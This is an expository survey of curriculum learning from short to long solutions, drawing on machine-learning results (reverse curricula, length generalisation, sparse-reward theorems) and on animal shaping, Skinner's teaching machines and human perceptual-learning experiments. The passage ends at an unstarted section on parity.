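# Curriculum learning from short solutions to longer ones

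## Short solutions, longer solutions and what a curriculum changes

In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks, or which starting points within a task, a learner trains on at each stage, usually with the easy ones first. The idea comes from teaching. Schools teach counting before algebra, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted, a method known as shaping. Of the many things that can make a task hard, the one considered here is the length of its solution, as in a maze that takes forty turns to solve rather than four. Researchers who order tasks by length hope either that practice on short tasks will make long ones learnable, or that a learner trained only on short solutions will produce longer ones.

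### Training by examples and training by reward

Most machine learning trains a model on examples. The model, typically a neural network, has many adjustable values called parameters. Training gives it a problem, compares its answer with the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a gradient update, and the number of updates is a common measure of the training budget. The examples normally arrive in random order, as Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues noted in *Curriculum Learning* (2021). A curriculum instead needs a criterion that ranks the examples by difficulty and a schedule for introducing the harder ones.

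In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, instead of copying right answers. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains the vocabulary through board games. The position on the board is the state, a move is an action, and the result of the game supplies the reward. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, from the opening position to the result, and the aim of training is to find a policy that earns as much reward per episode as possible. The same terms apply to language models. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) treats the question as the starting state, each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces as an action, and the question plus the answer so far as the new state.

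Often the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only on completing the task. A sparse reward is harder to find when the solution is long. Suppose each step offers four moves and only one of them is right. A learner that guesses will finish a two-step task about once in 16 episodes, and a ten-step task about once in a million. Real tasks are usually easier, since several routes may lead to the goal, but the chance of stumbling on a solution still tends to shrink exponentially with its length.

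The basic training method that Prakash and Buvanesh used samples five answers to each question and makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the average of the five. If all five score zero, every difference is zero, so the model's parameters don't change and it learns nothing from the failures.

### Two ways to build a curriculum

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general definition of a curriculum. It defines one as a graph whose nodes are batches of experience and whose arrows show which batches to train on before others, with all paths ending at one final node. In practice, most curricula are ordered lists of tasks. The paper's example is Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to full chess.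 Training usually moves to the next task when performance levels off, though a fixed number of episodes per task can also work.

A **problem-order curriculum** arranges problems from the shortest or easiest to the longest or hardest. The learner always starts each problem at the beginning and has to work through to the end. This curriculum suits both training by examples and training by reward, and it needs only problems of different sizes and some way to rank them.

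A **reverse curriculum** keeps the problem the same but moves the starting point. The learner begins near the end of a solution, where a step or two earns the reward. As it learns to succeed from there, the starting point moves back until it reaches the task's real beginning. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found starting points by taking short random walks outwards from the goal, while *Backplay* (2018) took them from a recorded demonstration of a solution. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a current version, starts training from the state at step T of a T-step demonstration, then from step T − δ for some small δ, and so on down to step 0. These methods require setting the environment to each chosen starting state, which is easy in a simulator and awkward with a physical robot.

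The term "reverse curriculum" can be misleading. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for training on hard problems before easy ones, which has nothing to do with starting points. "Hard-first order" is a clearer name for that.

### What it means for problems to have the same structure

School addition repeats one step for each column. To add 58,347 and 26,785, we start at the right, where 7 and 5 make 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the next column, 4, 8 and the carried 1 make 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Continuing leftwards gives 85,132. Adding ten-digit numbers takes ten repetitions instead of five, but the step is the same. Problems have the same structure when repeating one procedure solves them all, so that a longer problem needs more repetitions but no new kind of step.

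In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers with up to five digits, then tested them on numbers with six to twenty. Every model was perfect at five digits. At ten digits, some scored 0% and the best scored 99.9%. The difference came mainly from how the network encodes a digit's position. An absolute encoding gives each place its own label, so the network has to learn addition separately for every place and has had no practice with the label for the sixth. A relative encoding records the distances between digits instead, and those are much the same in any column. Even so, accuracy fell sharply at twenty digits. The best score in this comparison was 21%, though a medium-sized model tested separately reached 57%.

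Those figures have since improved a good deal. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) went from 40 digits in training to 100 in testing with over 98% accuracy, though the result depended heavily on the random initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Position Coupling* (2024) went from 30 digits to 200. But the 2023 split between 0% and 99.9% is still important to remember. When short and long problems share the same structure, there is a procedure that works at every length, but the model may have learned a shortcut that works on short problems instead.

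Longer solutions can also require a new kind of step. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a model star-shaped graphs, with several arms running out from a centre, and asked for the path from the centre to the tip of one arm. When the arms are as short as possible, the model only has to look up the target in the list of links. When each path has ten nodes, a solver working outwards from the centre must follow an arm to its tip and, if it is the wrong one, go back and try another. Practising look-ups gives the model no practice at going back.

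### Solution length, input length and difficulty

Solution length is the number of steps a solution needs, while input length is the size of the problem's text. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary addition because they grow together.

Input length and solution length differ if the task is to give only the last two digits of the sum, which mathematicians call addition modulo 100. The numbers can have twenty digits, but only two columns need adding. Jelassi and colleagues tried this too, and a model with absolute position encoding, which scored zero on ordinary ten-digit sums, got 73% right. Difficulty is distinct from both lengths. When they changed the modulus from 100 to 101, the input was no longer than before, but the answer required a division, and no model learned the task even at the five digits it trained on.

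The number of steps in a solution also depends on what counts as a step. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used two families of word problems. With n stated facts, a problem from the first family takes n − 1 inferences, each building on the last, while a problem from the second takes a single inference that combines all n facts. Both involve n − 1 arithmetic operations, and the authors acknowledge that the single inference could equally well count as n − 1 small ones.

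On mixed collections of problems, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, tested five language models on 607 new mathematics problems. The rank correlation between failure rate and length (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) was 0.28 for the problem text and 0.32 for the written solution. Both figures may be low because the set included only problems that strong models had failed to solve, which left few easy ones for comparison. The length of a solution also depends partly on who writes it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models. The correlation between these estimates and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ordering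 problems by length can therefore give a quite different curriculum from ordering them by difficulty. The two orders agree best within a family of problems that share one structure.

### Three claims and how to test them

When somebody reports that a curriculum worked, the report may mean any of three things.

The benefit of a curriculum may be an **ordering effect**, meaning that easy-first order beats random order with the same examples and training budget. A fair test changes only the order, but most easy-first schedules also start with a small set of examples and enlarge it. To separate the two changes, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained image classifiers in four ways: easy-first, hard-first, in random order with the training set growing on the same schedule, and with standard training. Over 35,200 updates, no order gave a statistically significant gain.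 Easy-first order did help when the budget was cut to 1,760 updates or fewer. Image classification has no meaningful solution length, so these results are not evidence about long problems.

A gain from the choice of data can also be mistaken for a gain from its order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the text that an easy-first run had used up to its best point, shuffled it, and trained a language model on it. This beat ordinary training on all the data, so part of the easy-first run's gain came from leaving out the hardest text. Training on the same text in easy-first order did better still, and only that further gain comes from the order.

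Studies of curricula should also state the training budget. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) trained models on algebra and then combinatorics, and in the opposite order, and measured the effect of order every 13 updates. The effect changed sign three times within one run, though the last change was probably noise. Neither subject was designated as the easy one, but a study of an easy-to-hard curriculum that measures only at the end would also miss any such changes. When a curriculum is made of separate tasks, the comparison also depends on whether the time spent on the easy tasks counts. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish "weak" accounting, which leaves that time out, from "strong" accounting, which includes it. Under weak accounting, a curriculum can look fast because much of its training isn't counted.

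**Reach** is a different claim. It means success on long training tasks that give no learning signal when the learner trains on them directly. The fair test compares two runs with the same learner, algorithm and budget, one trained only on the long tasks and the other on shorter ones too. The run without short tasks has to stay at zero success, because if it is only learning slowly, the comparison shows a gain in speed rather than reach.

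Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model to find paths in graphs with ten arms and ten nodes per path. It never found one under any of four training algorithms, three of which were meant to help when rewards are scarce. When they replaced half the training set with graphs that had five arms and five nodes per path, the plain algorithm learned to solve the large graphs too. The easy and hard problems were mixed from the start, so the experiment shows that including easier problems can help a model learn harder ones, but it doesn't test whether their order matters.

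Some easy problems did not help. When the easy graphs in the mixture had two-node paths or only two arms, the training reward stuck at about one half because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the rest. In the two-arm case, it often explored two branches and then stopped, a shortcut that had earned reward on two-arm graphs. Mixing all four sizes worked, which is useful when it is unclear in advance which easy problems will help.

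A reverse curriculum also aims at reach. Its training ends on the full task, so success there is no evidence about anything longer.

**Length generalisation** is success on problems longer than any in training. A test of it must keep the long problems out of the training set. The model should also master the lengths it trained on, because otherwise failure on longer ones means little. A language model with earlier training may have already seen long problems, so the test also needs its score from before the experiment. Mordig and colleagues met all these conditions. They trained small language models on word problems of one to five steps and tested them on six to eighteen, with the same number of updates for each ordering. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, solved 5% of ten-step problems before the experiment. Afterwards it solved 60% with random order and 63% with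 easy-first order. On problems of eleven or more steps, the figures were 27% and 28%. The model therefore generalised partially to longer problems, and the ordering made little difference. It didn't need easy-first order to start earning rewards, since it could already solve 39% of the five-step problems before training.

The two claims about long problems can still be connected. In a side experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh found that a model trained only on the five-arm, five-node graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Presumably, when a model trained on the mixture, what it learned from the smaller graphs led to its first successes on the larger ones, which then gave it rewards to train on.

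Some results fit none of the three claims. Jelassi and colleagues could not get their models to multiply numbers longer than those in training, so they added fifty 35-digit examples to a training set of 5,000, and accuracy at 35 digits rose to nearly 100%. Although they call this length generalisation, the training set now included 35-digit problems. It is not reach either, because each problem came with its correct answer, so the models never lacked a training signal. When they added long examples of even lengths only, the models learned those lengths but failed on the odd ones.

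## Experiments on staged instruction in people and animals

Animal trainers had to deal with sparse rewards long before programmers did. Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall and can teach it only by giving it food. The bird may never peck the spot on its own, so the trainer may have nothing to reward. Skinner started with something the pigeon already did. At first he fed it whenever it turned slightly towards the spot, from any part of the cage, and it began to turn that way more often. Then he held back the food until it moved a little towards the spot. After that he fed it only in positions closer and closer to the spot, then only when it moved its head forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot.

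Shaping works because behaviour varies. A pigeon standing near the wall will sometimes stretch its neck towards the spot, but one on the far side of the cage won't. Each stage therefore makes the next likely enough to occur and be rewarded. Skinner thought the final action might start with a probability of zero, so he was claiming that shaping could produce behaviour that would otherwise never occur.

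Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, with his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman. They taught a pigeon to swipe a small wooden ball down a toy bowling alley with its beak. Skinner wrote that the result "amazed us" (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). They had no comparison pigeon that got food only for bowling, though few people would expect such a bird to get far. Pecking a spot is a less convincing example of the need for shaping, because later experimenters found that pigeons come to peck a lit key if the light reliably precedes food, even when nobody has shaped them.

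Breland left academic psychology to train animals commercially with his wife Marian, and they found limits to the method. They taught a raccoon to drop a coin into a box for food. When they asked for two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together, as raccoons do with food, and never learned the task. The second coin required no new movement, so even repeating a mastered step once more can be too large a stage.

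### Teaching a sequence from either end

Shaping a peck makes a single action more exact. Trainers teach longer sequences of actions by chaining, which adds one action at a time. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, worked out how much time this saves.

Their model relies on conditioned reinforcement, the process by which a neutral event that predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that often hears a click before it gets food will learn to do things just to hear the click. In the model, each state S has a learned value w(S). When the animal moves from S to the next state S′, that value changes by

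Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)],

where u(S′) is the innate reward of the new state and α is a learning rate. The state just before the food gains value first, then the state before that, and so on back to the beginning.

An animal has to find the food before it can learn from the reward. If a task has l steps, with m possible behaviours at each step, and any mistake sends the animal back to the start, learning takes at least about mˡ attempts. With four steps and ten behaviours, that is about 10,000 attempts.

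Backward chaining is a reverse curriculum for animals that starts one step from the food. The animal has only one new action to learn at each stage, so training time grows in proportion to l × m, the number of steps times the number of possible actions. If one rewarded trial is enough to learn an action, the number of attempts falls from 10,000 to about 40. Forward chaining rewards the first action alone, then the first two together, then the first three. In the model, its training time also grows linearly. In practice, backward chaining requires the trainer to set up a half-finished task, while forward chaining requires the trainer to reward unfinished work.

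Enquist and colleagues compared the prediction for forward chaining with older data on macaques and pigeons, all trained by that method to press keys in a fixed order. As predicted, the number of attempts rose roughly linearly with the length of the sequence, though in one pigeon experiment only five of seven birds mastered four steps. The data therefore fit the model's account of learning with a curriculum, but the exponential rise in the number of attempts without one has only been calculated, not tested.

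Strict order may matter less than having some starts near the goal. If the animal in the model begins each attempt at a random step, learning time grows quadratically with the length of the sequence, which is slower than chaining but much faster than exponential time. Random starts help a lot even when they make up only a tenth of the attempts. A squirrel naturally gets a start near the goal when it finds a nut with a cracked shell and needs only the final prying movement.

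Easy tasks can also hinder the learning of harder ones. If a young predator can hunt either small prey, which takes one action to catch, or large prey, which takes several, it will be rewarded mostly for the small prey and may gradually stop practising on the large. A trainer can prevent this by withdrawing the easy task.

Teachers use worked examples in a way that resembles chaining. The student first studies a complete solution, then fills in one missing step, then two, until the student supplies every step. Backward fading removes steps starting with the last, while forward fading starts with the first. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites conflicting results on which is better. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill concluded that backward fading takes less time, while Moreno and colleagues found that novices learned most from forward fading. Comparing the two orders can't show whether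 students needed a curriculum at all.

### Skinner's teaching machines

Skinner (1958), in *Teaching Machines*, applied the same thinking to schoolwork. His machines presented a subject as a long series of "frames", each with a sentence or two and a blank to fill. The pupil had to compose the answer, because multiple-choice questions include plausible wrong answers, which the pupil might learn. On the model for younger children, the next frame appeared only after a correct response. Each step was meant to be small enough that the pupil could always take it, and the machine made the pupil take the steps in order.

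Six frames teach a child of eight or nine to spell "manufacture":

1. The child reads what the word means, sees it in a sentence about chair factories, and copies it.
2. The child picks out the part that it shares with "factory", and learns that this part comes from an old word for making.
3. The child does the same with "manual", whose root is an old word for hand.
4. One letter is missing in two places, and the child supplies it.
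5. The other letter that occurs twice is missing, and the child supplies that.
6. The sentence about chair factories returns with the whole word missing.

By then, Skinner reckoned, even a poor student would probably get it right, quite possibly without having made a single mistake on the way.

The gradual removal of help, which he called "vanishing", also works for longer material. To teach four lines of verse, the machine shows each line with a few unimportant letters missing, then repeats the lines with more letters missing. After 20 to 24 frames, the student can write out all four lines without seeing any text. The student works on the same four lines throughout, with less and less help.

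Skinner wanted pupils to work out that 9 × 7 = 63 instead of memorising it. Nine sevens are ten sevens less one seven, or 70 − 7. A pupil can check the answer in several ways. When nine is multiplied by a single digit, the digits of the answer add up to nine, and the tens digit is one less than the digit multiplied. Also, 7 and 9 lie on either side of 8, so their product is one less than 8 × 8. Pupils can use the same subtraction method to work out 9 × 23 without a separate step in the program to teach it. A program of this kind could in principle produce generalisation as well as recall.

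The drawback was the number of frames needed. Skinner estimated that four grades of spelling would take 20,000 to 25,000 frames, at five or six per word, and that three or four grades of arithmetic would take about the same number. He thought fifteen minutes a day would be enough for each subject.

Teachers objected that such easy material would not teach anyone to think. Skinner answered that students who cope with difficult material may do so because they are already good, without learning anything from the difficulty. He accepted that students could come to depend on the machine, and wanted the last frames of a program to wean them off it. His own evidence was weak. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe students worked through about 1,400 frames of a course on human behaviour, in a median time of fourteen and a half hours. They liked it and said that they learned more with less effort, but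 nobody tested them on the material, and all of them took the frames in the prescribed order.

### Scrambling the frames

An instructional program made of separate frames is easy to shuffle, and in the 1960s several research groups did this to test whether order affects learning. The test is unusually clean because students given the ordered and shuffled versions see the same frames and give the same number of answers.

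Most of the early tests found no significant harm from scrambling a logical sequence of instruction. Olivier (1971) reviewed them in *Program Sequence by Ability Interaction in Learning a Hierarchical Task* and listed four teams with this result: Roe, Case and Roe (1962), Levin and Baker (1963), Hamilton (1964), and Payne, Krathwohl and Gordon (1967). Wodtke, Brown, Sands and Fredericks (1968) tried scrambling two instructional programs. It made no difference to one on the anatomy of the ear, where a student can learn the parts in almost any order. It had a small effect on one about number bases, where later ideas build on earlier ones. Students given the scrambled version of that program made more errors mainly at the beginning, and by the end they made fewer than the others.

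A 1965 experiment by Merrill tested whether students learn more when they must master each level before going on to the next. Making them review and repeat a level before moving on did not significantly raise their final scores.

One reply was that the programs were too short for order to matter. Niedermeyer, reviewing such studies in 1968, limited his conclusion to fairly short sessions. But Jacobs and Maier (1965) had already run a longer test, reported in *The Effects of Variations in a Self-Instructional Program on Instructional Outcomes*. They randomly assigned 39 sixth-grade Spanish classes to ordered or scrambled frames for a semester, with no other instruction from the teacher. The two groups did not differ significantly in achievement, interest in learning or attitudes to programmed instruction. At thirty minutes a week, though, the semester probably came to less than ten hours of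 instruction.

Another reply was that students worked out the order for themselves. Payne and colleagues suggested that students with scrambled frames relied on memory and inductive reasoning. The design of the frames would have helped. Skinner had wanted them to be self-contained, and he noted that neighbouring frames were often so alike that one gave away the answer to another, so shuffling such a program loses much less information than shuffling the lines of a proof.

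Olivier tested the idea with an invented science, so that no student could know it already. In it, a cluster of particles moves around a nucleus according to ten rules, several of which depend on the output of earlier ones. Students learned the rules one at a time at a computer terminal, then predicted the system's readings line by line. Olivier scored each lesson order from 0 to 1 by the share of prerequisites taught before the rules that depend on them.

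This time order did matter. Among groups that saw exactly one example per rule, the average final score was 95.7% when every prerequisite came first and 86.2% when only a quarter did. The gap is larger than it looks, because a small group that had never studied the science scored 79.4% by picking up patterns from the feedback during the test. Scores dropped less with poor ordering for students who were good at inductive reasoning, as Payne's team would have predicted.

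Unexpectedly, complete reversal did less damage than partial disorder. Students who studied the rules in reverse order averaged 91.6%. The improvement over partial disorder was not statistically significant, but it appeared in three separate groups and in a pilot study. Olivier thought his index or something peculiar to the task might be responsible. A perfectly reversed list may also be easier to reorder mentally than a jumbled one.

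These results are not evidence against shaping, which is meant for learners who would otherwise get no signal to learn from. In these programs, every student got a usable lesson from every frame, whatever its position. The scrambling experiments can therefore show whether order affects learning, but not whether staging lets learners master tasks they otherwise couldn't. They suggest that when each lesson includes its own answer, order has a small effect on people, but a noticeable one if the lessons depend heavily on one another.

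### Easy distinctions before hard ones

Psychologists have found stronger effects of order when people and animals learn to tell similar things apart. Learners who can't distinguish two sounds or shapes may learn to do so if training starts with a large difference and gradually narrows it. Pavlov showed this in dogs. In *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017) describe their earlier experiment, in which people learned to discriminate birdsongs of different speeds. One group went from easy pairs to hard ones, another went from hard to easy, a third had them in random order, and a fourth had only hard pairs. The easy-to-hard group did best and the hard-to-easy group did worst. The random and hard-to-easy groups also had easy pairs, so the difference is evidence that order matters. However, difficulty in this experiment depended on how alike the sounds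 were, not on how many steps a solution needed.

Researchers disagree about why easy-to-hard training helps. One view is that easy examples only direct attention, so a sentence of instruction would work as well. A listener who has to separate tones of 1,000 and 1,005 hertz, for example, may not realise that pitch is what matters and may waste time on loudness or duration. Starting with 1,000 and 1,300 hertz makes it obvious. In line with this view, Pashler and Mozer found that the advantage of easy-to-hard training disappeared when they told people beforehand which feature to attend to. Ahissar and Hochstein found that a single easy trial of each kind was enough to start people learning a visual task on which few otherwise made progress. Easy trials seem to have extended what people could learn in this experiment, even without a graded series of steps.

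Wisniewski and colleagues doubted that attention alone explained the benefit of starting with easy trials. They trained 22 adults to sort rapidly rising tones into fast and slow, after telling them that speed was what mattered. Each person heard a mix of low-pitched and high-pitched tones. In one pitch range the difference in speed shrank over four blocks of trials, while in the other it was small from the start. If easy trials only drew attention to speed, the benefit should have carried over to both ranges. Yet people did better afterwards in the range where they had started with easy trials, which suggests that training had also changed how they perceived those sounds. Because one range included easy trials and the other had none, this experiment, unlike the birdsong one, can't separate the effect of order from the effect of including easy examples.

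Practice on easy examples is not always effective. *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* reports an experiment in which people learned to distinguish spiral patterns. Those who trained on similar patterns improved more on similar patterns than those who trained on very different ones. According to *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children*, people learned less from sounds that were too easy to tell apart, but still learned from very difficult pairs and even from identical ones. Neither result contradicts the birdsong experiment, because training only on easy pairs is not a curriculum. But they show that beginners can learn directly from some hard tasks, which leaves less for a curriculum to add.

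Experiments with invented languages bear more directly on the question of length. In a centre-embedded sentence, one clause sits inside another, as in "the dog the boy saw barked", and the inner clause can contain another in turn. Poletiek, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned*, found that people learned simple grammars of this kind better when they saw the simple strings first, at least when the embedded clauses had a fixed position and length. Cho, Szkudlarek and Tabor (2016), in *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, found that people acquired a recursive rule gradually, so staged teaching could affect how they learn it.

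### Shaping a neural network

People bring years of learning to an experiment and can fill in much that the teacher leaves out, which a newly built neural network can't do. In *Flexible shaping*, Krueger and Dayan (2009) used such a network to study shaping as a way of breaking a task into components. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (2011), gives the details.

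The task, 12-AX, presents a stream of digits and letters, and the network answers "left" or "right" to each. It should answer "right" only to an X directly after an A when the most recent digit was 1, or to a Y directly after a B when that digit was 2. The task is hard because the network has to remember the digit through up to four pairs of letters while also remembering the previous letter. The network was an LSTM, a type with memory units that can hold information over many steps.

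Krueger divided the training into seven stages. The first four taught the network to remember whether it had last seen a 1 or a 2, over gaps of up to 12, 25, 40 and finally 60 symbols. The next two taught it to react to whatever followed an A, and then to whatever followed a B. The seventh was the full task.

Networks trained on the full task from the beginning took 186 epochs on average, where an epoch is about 150 symbols. Shaped networks took 39 epochs on the full task, plus the equivalent of 74 on the earlier stages. Shaping therefore reduced total training by about 40%, and training on the full task by almost 80%. Nearly all the unshaped networks also learned the task, so shaping made learning faster rather than making it possible. The gain is not purely an effect of ordering, because the unshaped networks never trained on the preparatory tasks.

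The benefit also depended on protecting what the network had already learned. Krueger gave each new part of the task a fresh memory unit and switched off the old ones until the final stage. When he left all the units active throughout, the later lessons interfered with the earlier ones, and the full task alone took 235 epochs, longer than with no shaping. Doubling the number of units reduced this only to 210 epochs.

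Longer sequences made shaping more valuable. With up to 40 pairs of letters between digits, the unshaped networks needed 715 epochs, each about seven times as long as in the original task. That is roughly 750,000 symbols, compared with 28,000 originally.

Krueger also took networks that had learned the task with at most four pairs between digits and tested them, without further training, on 5, 10 and 40 pairs. Errors rose much more steeply in the unshaped networks. The 5-pair and 10-pair results are weak evidence of length generalisation, because the shaped networks had already practised remembering a digit across 60 symbols and ten pairs contain only 20. Only the 40-pair test, with gaps of up to 80 symbols, went beyond their training. A fairer comparison would have given the unshaped networks some practice with long gaps too.

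Shaping also affected which errors the networks made. When Krueger withheld certain letter pairs from the full task, shaped networks tended to classify the new pairs by their first letter, which the easy early stages had taught them to rely on, and unshaped networks by their second. This training helped with some new pairs and hurt with others. On CY, shaped networks had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 11.4% for unshaped networks. On BZ, shaped networks had an error rate of 2.5%, while unshaped networks made no errors.

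Krueger also gave the task to people. Some learned it in a single session, and the same shaping stages raised average final performance, though he called these data initial.

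## Mathematical results on why easy-first training helps

Enquist and colleagues calculated how much chaining shortens an animal's search for its first reward, and computer scientists have made similar calculations for programs. A learner trained on examples doesn't have to search, because each example comes with its answer, but the choice of examples still affects how far each update moves the learner towards a good solution. Researchers have proved that easy-first training can help with or without search, though the proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

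### The blind cliff walk

The simplest model of the search is the blind cliff walk, which Schaul and colleagues devised in 2015. A walker has to cross N states in a row. In each state, one action moves it to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. Salimans and Chen used this model in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) to explain why they trained a game-playing program backwards from a recorded game.

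An untrained walker picks the right action half the time. To get the reward, it must make N right choices in a row, which has probability (1/2)ᴺ, so it needs about 2ᴺ attempts on average, or 1,048,576 for N = 20. It learns nothing from the failed attempts, because a fall after nineteen right steps earns the same reward as a fall after none.

If the walker instead starts one step from the end, it has only one choice to make and finds the reward in two attempts on average. It then starts two steps from the end, where it has only one new choice to make because it has already learned the last one. Each of the N stages takes about two attempts, so the total for N = 20 is about 40.

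Counting steps is fairer than counting attempts, because later attempts are longer. Salimans and Chen estimated that learning the right action takes roughly N steps per state, or N² steps in total, which is 400 for N = 20. If one reward is enough to fix an action for good, the exact figure is lower. At the stage that starts k steps from the end, the walker falls once on average, which takes one step, and then succeeds in k steps. The total over all 20 stages is 230 steps. A walker that always starts at the beginning takes about two million steps to reach its first reward, since its attempts last two steps on average.

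Real learning algorithms need more than one reward to learn an action, so Salimans and Chen ran a standard algorithm on cliffs of different lengths and measured how many steps it took to solve each with 95% probability. As predicted, the number of steps grew quadratically with the cliff's length when the starting point moved back along a demonstration, and exponentially when every attempt started at the beginning.

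The calculation assumes that the learner stores a separate choice for each state and does not generalise between them. It also assumes that resetting the walker to any position takes no effort, and that the trainer knows from a demonstration where to put it. Finally, it assumes that there is only one correct path. With several routes to the reward, random search would succeed sooner than the formula predicts, and the curriculum would save less.

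### A theorem about distance from the goal

*Backplay* extends the argument to a learner that can move away from the goal as well as towards it. The learner moves between neighbouring nodes of a graph, with a penalty of 1 per step, until it reaches a goal. To make the problem tractable, all nodes at the same distance from the goal are assumed to be equally good, and the chance of moving closer or further away is assumed to depend only on the current distance.

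The theorem uses three symbols:

- M is the greatest distance from the goal, which is where the learner normally starts.
- m is the number of steps by which the starting point moves back at each stage.
- α is the probability that a step takes the learner one step closer to the goal.

Up to constant factors, the amount of training needed is at most (M²/m) · α^(−m) with the reverse curriculum and at least M · α^(−M/2) without it.

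A learner that starts m steps from the goal walks straight there with probability α^m, so it needs about α^(−m) attempts to succeed once. Each attempt lasts at most M steps. After a success, the learner knows the value of a state it didn't know before, which in effect brings the goal a step closer. The rest of the stage then takes fewer steps, so most of the stage's steps go toward the first success. There are M/m stages, and multiplying the three quantities gives the first formula. The trainer can keep the exponent small by choosing a small m, whereas without a curriculum the exponent is M/2, which depends on the task.

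Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, and each step leads closer with probability 1/4 and away otherwise. If the starting point moves back one step at a time, the formula gives 400 × 4 = 1,600. Moving back five steps at a time gives about 82,000. Always starting at the beginning gives about 21 million. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures only show how quickly the gap between the methods grows.

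The paper states the theorem without restricting α, but the exponential lower bound can't hold for every value. When α is 1/2, a learner on a straight path is equally likely to step either way, and it gets from one end to the other in about M² steps. The theorem applies only to tasks in which an untrained learner tends to drift away from the goal.

### Starting anywhere along the demonstration

A simpler method is to start each attempt at a random point on the whole demonstration throughout training. One attempt in M then starts right next to the goal. When α is small, nearly all early successes come from these attempts, so the chance of success is about α/M. The learner therefore needs about M/α attempts of up to M steps each, or M²/α steps, to learn the value of the state next to the goal. Working back through all M states takes about M³/α steps.

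With the numbers above, this comes to 32,000 steps, compared with 1,600 for the moving start and 21 million for always starting at the beginning. Having some starts near the goal removes the exponential growth in steps. Putting the starts in order reduces the steps by only a further factor of M, which is 20 here. Enquist and colleagues found the same gap in their model of animal learning, where learning time grew linearly under chaining and quadratically under random starts.

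A factor of M can still be decisive when a demonstration lasts thousands of moves. Salimans and Chen's recorded game lasted about fifteen minutes, and they found that starting from its states gave no benefit unless the starting point moved gradually backwards.

### When the demonstration misleads

*Backplay* also describes tasks in which its method should not help. In one maze, the demonstration reaches the goal by a roundabout route through a poor region, although a much better route leads off in another direction from the start. A learner trained from the demonstration's states spends most of its early training in the poor region, so it is less likely to find the better route than one that always starts at the beginning. The reverse curriculum may still improve on the demonstration's route, but it will have trouble beating ordinary training.

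The other example is a binary tree, in which every node except the leaves has two branches. The learner starts at a random leaf and must reach the root. A demonstration shows the path from one leaf to the root. Half the leaves are on the other side of the tree, and their paths meet the demonstration only at the root, where the task ends. A quarter of the paths join it one step before the root, an eighth two steps before, and so on. On average, a random path shares only about one step with the demonstration, however tall the tree is. The cliff walk avoids this problem because it has a single starting point and a single path.

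### Why easy examples give steadier updates

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, studied how a curriculum could help in linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data points. Every example comes with its answer, so the help can't come from making rewards easier to find. The paper defines a point's difficulty as the squared error that the best possible line makes on it, so easy points lie near that line and hard points lie far from it. A hard point is equally likely to be above or below the line.

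A simple case is estimating a single number. Suppose the best estimate is 10, the learner starts at 0, and each example moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that example's value. An easy example has a value of 10 and moves the estimate to 1. Hard examples have values of 5 or 15 and move it to 0.5 or 1.5. The average is still 1, but the scatter makes the average squared distance from the best estimate larger. That squared distance starts at 100 and falls to 81 after the easy example, but to 81.25 on average after a hard one.

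Weinshall and colleagues proved that this is true in general for linear regression. The expected progress from one update is smaller for harder points. Compared with a point that lies exactly on the best line, a point of difficulty Ψ² loses

4η²Ψ²E[r²]

of progress, where η sets the size of the update and E[r²] is the average squared length of the input. In the example, η is 0.05, Ψ² is 25 and r is 1, which gives the missing 0.25.

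This loss does not depend on how far the learner still has to go. The theorem therefore implies that easy points are better at every stage, and it gives no reason to move on to hard ones. A curriculum helps at the beginning because it mostly uses easy points then. By the end it samples all the data, as ordinary training does, and Weinshall and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover final performance.

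Their experiments with image classifiers were consistent with this. At the start of training, updates from easy images were much closer to the ideal direction (computed from the whole training set) than updates from hard images. After 20 passes through the data, the difference was insignificant. Easy-first order always sped up early training, but it improved final accuracy only when the task was relatively difficult, for instance because the network was very small. Wu and colleagues likewise found that easy-first order helped only when the training budget was limited.

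A second theorem qualifies the advice to start with easy examples. If the updates are small and the data meet a technical condition, then among points of equal difficulty, the learner progresses faster on those that its current line fits worse. The best examples are therefore those that a perfect model would fit well but the current model fits poorly.

### Parity

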